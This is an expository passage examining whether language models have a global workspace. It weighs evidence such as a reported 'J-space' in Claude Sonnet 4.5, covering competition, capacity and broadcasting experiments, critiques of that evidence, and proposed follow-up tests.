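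When a model reads "the city with the Eiffel Tower", its middle layers might represent Paris at the word "Tower". If a later sentence asks which country the city is in, an attention head can read that stored state, even though "Paris" never appears in the text. The stored states can also preserve traces of tokens that were not chosen. If "Vielen" had a 40% chance and the program drew "Danke", the text contains no sign of "Vielen", but some of the states that made it likely remain. The suppressed image left similar traces in Hesse and Tsao's monkeys.

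Chandaria and colleagues write that the system resets completely between forward passes and that nothing persists beyond the string of output tokens. In one sense this is correct. If someone deleted the stored states and ran the same model on the text again, it would compute essentially the same numbers, so storing them saves computation but adds no information that the text lacks.

But a later position may not have enough layers left to repeat that work. If it takes six layers to get from "the city with the Eiffel Tower" to Paris, a head in layer 7 at a later position can use the answer immediately, leaving five layers for the rest of the question. Later positions therefore receive some of what the model computed, through the stored states, as well as the word it chose.

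Experiments also suggest that models use these states. Chandaria and colleagues cite Beckmann and Butlin (2026), who edited stored states from earlier in a conversation and found that this changed what the model said it was. If later steps depended only on the tokens, the edits would have made no difference.

He and Wu's method of swapping messages could show how much a model's later answers depend on a token and how much on the stored states that token produced. Researchers could replace the token while keeping its stored states, then replace the stored states while keeping the token, and compare the effects on the answers. If the answers depended mostly on the stored states, the token would be a bottleneck for the model's output but not for communication between its parts.

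### An object that nobody chose

Even when the tokens are consistent with one another, they may not fix a single interpretation. Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A person asks a chatbot to think of an object without naming it, then tries to guess it with yes-or-no questions. A human player would choose an object at the start and keep it. According to Shanahan and colleagues, the chatbot doesn't commit to any object and only gives answers consistent with its previous ones.

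Suppose 16 objects are possible at the start and each answer rules out half of those that remain. After three answers, two are left, perhaps a horse and a cow. The person gives up and asks what the object was, and the chatbot answers "a horse". If she regenerates that answer, the chatbot may say "a cow", which also fits everything it said before. It is as if someone answered every question about the Necker cube consistently without having seen either version of it.

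Shanahan and colleagues argue that this could not happen if the chatbot had really thought of an object at the start. That seems right if thinking of an object means fully committing to it. Generating the last answer again leaves the earlier text, and therefore the stored states, unchanged, so a firm choice recorded in those states should have produced the same answer both times. But the model could still have leaned towards the horse from the start, say with a probability of 70%, and the random draw would then produce something else 30% of the time. Experimenters could measure such a lean by generating the last answer a hundred times, and doing the same at an earlier point in the game.

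This limits what the translation example can show. "Danke schön" and "Vielen Dank" mean the same thing, so choosing between them settles only the wording. In twenty questions, the model settles the wording at every step while the object remains undecided. Sometimes choosing the wording also settles the interpretation, as when a speech transcription program has to write either "I scream" or "ice cream". But a workspace in Baars's sense would have to settle the interpretation even when the next word doesn't depend on it.

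Shanahan and colleagues mention an easy remedy, which is for the chatbot to write the object's name in a monologue that the user doesn't see. It could then read "horse" at every later step, and its answers would have to fit that word. So the token stage can settle an interpretation once the model puts it into words.

### Building the bottleneck around the model

Some programs already use notes of this kind. Park and colleagues (2023) created characters in a simulated town called Smallville whose observations, beliefs and plans are stored as sentences in a text file, the memory stream. A language model scores each entry for importance. When a character has to act, a retrieval function ranks the entries by importance, recency and relevance, and passes only those near the top to the language model.

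Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini judge that these characters fall short of a global workspace. Everything goes into the memory stream, so nothing has to compete for entry. The same stream handles perception, beliefs and plans, so it isn't clear that there are separate specialists. The retrieval function does create a bottleneck of sorts, but on the way out of the stream, by limiting what reaches the language model.

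Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's own design, with its separate specialists and competition for 50 places, is meant to correct this. They require the competition to depend both on how strongly the specialists put their contents forward and on what is already in the workspace. They also require the workspace to send its contents back to enough of the specialists. The language model itself does not have to change, because all the new parts belong to the program around it. They therefore call the changes technically trivial, and they conclude that if global workspace theory is correct, such an agent would be conscious.

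Butlin and colleagues were more cautious about the systems of 2023 and considered none of them a strong candidate. But according to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, they too thought engineers could probably implement most of the proposed indicators with existing methods and some changes to the architecture.

If the agent's workspace contains 50 sentences of 20 tokens each, the language model receives 1,000 tokens and can process them all in parallel. Its attention heads can combine information from any of the 50 sentences, so no single sentence has to win. The program outside the transformer limits what enters it, and the model outputs only one sampled token at a time, but between input and output the transformer can use many contents at once.

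## Claude Sonnet 4.5: what measurements of competition show

Training could give a transformer a workspace with limited capacity, even though its design does not require one. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), by Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, reports signs of such a workspace in the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. Because they worked for the developer, the researchers could read and change the model's internal states. But Anthropic was also studying its own product, so outside checks matter more than usual.

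The candidate workspace in Claude Sonnet 4.5 is the J-space, which captures what the model is disposed to put into words. To be a workspace in the strict sense, it would need a single, system-wide competition for entry.

### Words the model has not said

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, shows which words an internal state tends to make the model say. Suppose the researchers slightly change the residual stream at one position in a middle layer. This changes the stream in the final layer, at that position and later ones, and so makes some words more likely. The effect might depend on the particular text, so the researchers average it over many positions in 1,000 texts:

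J = average of (change in the final-layer stream ÷ small change in the middle-layer stream)

If a change adds 2 to the score of "spider" in half the texts and nothing in the rest, its average effect is 1. If it adds 2 in only one text out of 1,000, the average is 0.002. The lens therefore picks out states that generally make the model more likely to say a word.

The lens ranks every token in the vocabulary when applied to the stream at any position. Each token has its own direction in the stream, called its J-lens vector. The J-space is the set of states that can be built by adding a small number of these vectors, usually no more than 25, with positive weights. Gurnee and colleagues number layers by percentage depth, so layer 38 is 38% of the way through the model. The rankings make little sense in roughly the first third of the model, and in the last few layers they mostly show the next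 token. The researchers therefore place the workspace between about layers 38 and 92.

In one test, the model had to complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the "spider" vector with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6.

The researchers also tested whether different processes could use the same content. Replacing "France" with "China" in the J-space changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent to those for China. Across 16 kinds of question, such replacements put the matching answer first in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the researchers doubled the replacements' strength. They worked in 42 of 48 trials with countries but in none of the 48 with number words at normal strength. So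 there is good evidence of broadcasting for some contents and much less for others.

Much of the information the model uses stays outside the J-space. When it continues a text with lines of a fixed width, it breaks them at about the right place, but no character count appears in the lens. When asked how long a line is, it answers "46", and numbers appear in the lens at twenty positions. Changing counts in the forties to the sixties changes the answer to "65", but the same change does not affect where the model breaks lines. The task evidently influences what enters the J-space, so information can stay out because the task doesn't call for it, even if no competing information excluded it.

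### A word halfway between two countries

To look for something like ignition, Gurnee and colleagues gave the model blends of two words, made by mixing the lists of numbers that represent them. They took sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___" and filled the gap with

(1 − α) × country B + α × country A

The model receives an ordinary B when α is 0 and an ordinary A when α is 1. The researchers put each of 16 pairs of countries into 40 sentences, giving 640 combinations, and varied α from 0 to 1 for each combination.

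At every layer, the model's state was scored by where it lay between its state for pure B, counted as 0, and its state for pure A, counted as 1. In the early layers, the state roughly followed the mixture, so a blend with 30% of A scored about 0.3. From about layer 38, the state stayed near one end and switched abruptly to the other as the share of A passed a threshold.

For each pair, the researchers then chose the value of α that balanced the average response most evenly. In the early layers, most states at this value were near 0.5. By about halfway through the model, the J-space parts of the states had split into two groups, one near 0 and one near 1, with few cases in between. Volunteers' ratings of barely audible vowels split in a similar way.

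Two independent detectors, one for each country, would probably not produce this split. If the directions for the two countries are perpendicular and equally long, a state that fully represents both countries lies halfway between pure A and pure B, and so does a state that represents neither. At an even blend, both detectors would respond if their thresholds were 0.4, and neither would if their thresholds were 0.6. The state would be at 0.5 in either case. Few J-space states were at 0.5, so one country seems to have been present without the other.

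This is good evidence that the model settles on one reading of a word. But the two readings contradict each other, so the result doesn't show that compatible contents exclude each other too.

### Does a sudden change show competition?

The sharp switch also occurs outside the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues defined the width of the transition as the change in α needed to move the state from 10% to 90% of the way between the two countries. They measured it separately for the parts of the state inside and outside the J-space. Both transitions became much sharper between about layers 21 and 42. The transition inside the J-space was somewhat sharper and reached its minimum width earlier, but by the middle of the workspace layers the rest of the state had also split into two groups.

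Much of this sharpening happened before layer 38, where the researchers place the start of the workspace. The model may therefore have largely chosen a reading before the word entered the J-space, just as the visual system seems to largely choose between two images before any workspace is involved. The researchers also cite Janiak and colleagues, who found that states in the middle layers of models change little as the input gradually changes, then jump at sharp boundaries. Such jumps could simply be how trained networks sort inputs into categories.

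The blend makes competition hard to detect because more of A always means less of B. A's signal would weaken as B's grew even if neither affected the other inside the model. A better test would keep A constant and strengthen only B. Rescaling of the residual stream would still weaken A's response a little, so only a larger drop would show that B was suppressing A.

The brain experiments also differ in that the same stimulus can produce either of two responses on different trials, whereas the model computes essentially the same state each time it is given the same sentence and blend. The two groups came from different sentences and pairs of countries, each of which may have had its own threshold.

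A sudden rise from one layer to the next is even weaker evidence of competition. When a related model, Claude Opus 4.5, works out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the intermediate result 21 reaches the top of the lens at about layer 71, followed by 42 about eight layers later and 49 near the end. A result can appear at a particular layer just because the model has computed it by then. A high value on the Ignition Index, which Rahbar proposed in a single-author preprint in 2026, is also weak evidence of competition if it reflects only a steep rise across layers. To show competition, researchers need to find that one content rises less because another is present.

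### Eighty words and a few places

Gurnee and colleagues measured the J-space's capacity by trying to reconstruct the model's state at each position from J-lens vectors, adding them one at a time. They stopped when another vector improved the reconstruction by less than a random direction would. In the workspace layers, they typically stopped at about 25 vectors. These vectors explained at most 10% of the variation in the state beyond what random directions explained, so most of the model's activity lies outside the J-space.

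Twenty-five vectors may represent fewer than 25 separate ideas. After the model read only the word "shark", the lens also showed "whale", "fish", "swimming", "submarine" and "ocean". The researchers therefore gave the model lists of 80 words and counted, at each comma, how many of the words it had read so far were among the top 25 in the lens.

When the words were unrelated, about six were present across all the workspace layers, however long the list became, and only one or two were present in a single layer. But when all the words belonged to one category, such as animals, nearly the whole list was present after the first few items, including words the model had not yet read. The model's capacity is therefore small or large depending on whether we count the category or the words in it, just as the capacity of Baars's spectator in the football stadium depends on whether we count the scene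 or its parts.

A new category quickly replaced the old one. When eight animals were followed by colours, colour words dominated the lens after the first colour. In lists made of four blocks of 20 words, each category disappeared within a few words of the start of the next. Within a block, though, words stayed present long after the model had read them. So the old words disappeared more because a new topic had arrived than because time had passed.

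The measure may exaggerate this apparent competition for a limited store, because only 25 tokens can be in the top 25 at one layer. Suppose the animal tokens stay at a score of 5 while 30 colour-related tokens rise from 2 to 6. Every animal token then drops out of the top 25, although none has become weaker. The researchers found the same broad difference between related and unrelated lists with other cut-offs, but every cut-off based on rank has this problem. They could check for real displacement by measuring whether the animal vectors weaken when the first colour appears.

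The model also was not told to keep the words in mind, and because it can look back at earlier words, it has little need to keep them all active. The number of words active at once may therefore be well below its capacity. A fairer test of capacity would ask it to concentrate on six or more unrelated things at once.

### Two things in mind at once

The researchers told the model to copy an unrelated sentence while concentrating on two things, either two concepts, such as citrus fruits and farm animals, or a concept and a calculation, such as citrus fruits and 3² − 2. The sentence did not mention either one, so any trace of them in the lens had to come from the instructions.

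Gurnee and colleagues checked whether the second task appeared in the top ten at each position where the first one did. For comparison, they repeated the check using the second task's presence in a separate prompt that contained only that task. This shows how often the two would appear together if neither affected the other.

| What the model had to hold | Chance that the second task was also present | Same chance using separate prompts |
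|---|---|---|
| Two concepts | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| A concept and a computed answer | 0.09 | 0.29 |

Two concepts shared positions almost as often as expected by chance. At the fragment "ook" in "crookedly", for example, words for fruit and farm animals were mixed in the same ranking. But a concept and an answer shared positions less than a third as often as expected. In one example, fruit words appeared at "ook" and the answer to the sum appeared at "on".

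This result is probably the best evidence of competition between compatible contents. The comparison accounts for the possibility that each task tends to show up at certain positions even when done alone. Rank also seems unlikely to explain the whole effect, because two concepts could both fit in the top ten. But if two concepts can share a position, the J-space doesn't generally limit entry to one content.

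The sum may interfere more because the model has to calculate it. In the earlier single-task test, the lens showed "arithmetic", then "nine", then "seven" in successive layers. A calculation that passes through several states may need more of the model's machinery than a concept that only has to stay active. This resembles the account of human multitasking in which tasks interfere because they share machinery, although the experiment does not identify what the two tasks share.

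Doing both tasks caused moderate interference. The answer reached the top five in the lens somewhere in the copied sentence on 95% of trials when the sum was the only task, and on 72% when the model also had to hold a concept. The other declines were smaller. The model was only copying a sentence, so these figures measure whether the answer appeared in the lens. The researchers could test whether the interference also causes mistakes by asking for the answer afterwards.

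### Naming anything but France

Another experiment set an obvious response against an instruction to avoid it. The model read that a trip "included croissants, the Louvre, and a climb up the famous iron tower". It then had to name either the country described or a different country. Gurnee and colleagues used 63 such items, and the model normally got all of them right under both instructions.

Removing the "France" vector from the later workspace layers made the model less likely to say "France", whether it was told to name the country or told not to. Removing it from the earlier workspace layers, 38 to 54, hardly affected the model's ability to name France, but made it about five times as likely to say "France" when told not to. Removing another country's vector had a much smaller effect.

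This fits the idea that a workspace helps to override a habit, as in the Stroop task. It fits less well with the idea that the right response wins entry and keeps the wrong one out. The model apparently needs to represent France in the J-space to avoid saying "France", so the choice of what to say must happen later or somewhere else.

### An answer kept back

The J-space may also contain a choice before the model reveals it. In a test with seven examples, the user asked the model to think of something from a category without naming it yet. The item the model later named already ranked at or near the top of the lens output while the model was reading the request. This typically did not happen in the base model, an earlier version not yet trained to act as an assistant.

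This is relevant to twenty questions, where a chatbot can give consistent answers without having chosen an object. If the model did choose an item early and keep to it, it could have made that commitment in the J-space. In a related test, the model thought of a sport and was about to answer "Soccer". When the researchers replaced the soccer vector with the rugby vector, it answered "Rugby", so the J-space's content can affect which item the model reports.

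Seven examples are too few to show that the model reliably commits to a choice. A strong preference could also explain the result. If the model nearly always names soccer when asked for a sport, soccer may appear early in the lens and be the final answer without the model having committed to it. The researchers could test this by sampling the answer many times from the same point in the conversation, preferably in a category where the model's answers usually vary. If the item in the lens matched the answer only as often as the model's general preferences predict, there would be no sign of commitment.

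### What researchers outside Anthropic make of it

In their commentary, Dehaene and Naccache call the discovery of the J-space "a landmark in consciousness research". They accept that its contents are globally available, one of their two requirements for a conscious machine. They are more cautious about competition, writing that ignition "remains to be fully demonstrated".

They originally objected that Anthropic had shown limited capacity but not sudden, competitive entry into the workspace. They suggested showing a vision model a picture at gradually increasing contrast. If the theory applied, early layers would respond in proportion to the contrast, while the J-space would switch on at a threshold. They also suggested asking a model to hold two concepts at once to see whether one interfered with the other. Only this second test could reveal competition, because the first uses a single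 picture with nothing competing against it.

Some of the experiments came after their first draft, partly in response to their questions. They interpret the country blends as showing a rapid change from ambiguity to an all-or-none representation, and the two-task results as signs of limited capacity. But they say it is still unclear whether the limits resemble those of the human workspace.

The researchers also changed their view of the J-space's size. At first, 25 active concepts seemed far more than the three or four slots usually attributed to human working memory. After the list experiments, they concluded that the J-space holds only a few coherent ideas, typically one or two in each layer. They suggest that all of its content may be best understood as a single "state of mind". This would bring the J-space closer to a workspace with one content, but only if there is a way to tell one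 state of mind from two. For example, citrus fruits and farm animals could count as two ideas or as a single thought about farming.

Dehaene and Naccache also propose testing whether the J-space helps hold information across a delay. In Anthropic researcher Jack Lindsey's version of the test, the first word in a sequence determines the last, and the number of words between them varies. They say preliminary results suggest that suppressing the J-space makes the last word harder to predict when there is a gap, but not when the two words are adjacent. This supports a role for the J-space in connecting separated pieces of information, but it doesn't show that those pieces compete.

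Anthropic published their assessment with other invited responses in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). The other contributors are Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who study possible consciousness in AI systems, and Neel Nanda, who leads research on the inner workings of language models at Google DeepMind. Nanda's contribution includes an independent replication of some of the findings on an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download. The replication is a valuable check on the general method, but the case for competition depends on particular tests, especially those with lists and two tasks, which other researchers would also need to repeat.

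Gurnee and colleagues have not identified what causes a representation to enter the J-space. A question or instruction can bring a content in, but they do not know whether this happens because the content outcompetes others, because a head copies it there, or because a later layer computes it when needed. Until researchers find the mechanism, calling the process competitive remains an interpretation. Gurnee and colleagues have released code for the lens, so others can apply it to open models.

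### A limit at each position

Even if contents compete to enter the J-space, they do so separately at each position. A text of 1,000 tokens has 1,000 residual streams, and each can contain a different small set of contents. If each held six unrelated words, the whole text could hold 6,000. The J-space can therefore have a small capacity at every position without the whole system having a small-capacity workspace.

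A token's position can also be compared to a moment in time. When the model writes, it produces positions one after another, so a limit at each one resembles a limit on what a person can think about at each moment. On this view, it isn't odd for the model to think of fruit at "ook" and a number at "on", because a person's thoughts can change just as quickly. The comparison works less well when the model reads a long question, because it can process all the positions in parallel.

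A word that has left the J-space at one position may still be active at the position where the model read it, and a later attention head can retrieve it from there. Gurnee and colleagues compare this to the silent storage that some theories attribute to human memory, but they think language models can use the strategy much more reliably.

Some attention heads carry J-space contents from position to position. The researchers selected the 1% of heads in the workspace layers that copy J-lens vectors most strongly and with the least mixing. When they switched these heads off, 67% of the top 25 tokens stayed in the top 25 in the most affected layers, compared with 86% when they switched off the same number of randomly chosen heads.

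The same heads help the model report content from earlier in the text. In one experiment, the researchers added a vector for a word such as "lightning" to the user's message and asked the model whether it had detected an implanted thought. The model reported the right word 54% of the time, but only 9% with these heads switched off. So these heads are a fairly specialised route for passing information from one position to later ones.

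The researchers found that in the middle layers, the same concept tends to stay at the top of the lens across nearby positions. Copying can make positions more alike, but nearby words are also often about the same topic, and copying doesn't force positions to agree because the heads can only copy forwards. In "The bank was steep", the model processes "bank" without access to "steep", so the state at "bank" may favour the financial meaning. Later positions can adopt the other meaning, but they can't correct the earlier state. The corners of the Necker cube, by contrast, could all keep influencing each other until they agreed.

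The disagreement may be harmless, because only the final position determines the next token, and the computation there can use the right meaning of "bank" without the wrong one. But that selection applies only to the final position, and the earlier state remains available to other heads and positions. None of the reported experiments reveals a process that selects one meaning for all of them.

The replacement experiments could be adapted to look for a single contest across the whole system. When researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space, they made the same change throughout the question. They could instead make half the positions represent Spanish and half French, then ask the model for the language, a greeting and a famous author. If there is a single contest, all three answers should match the same language. If one answer matched Spanish and another French, different parts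 of the model would be using different positions, each with its own winner.
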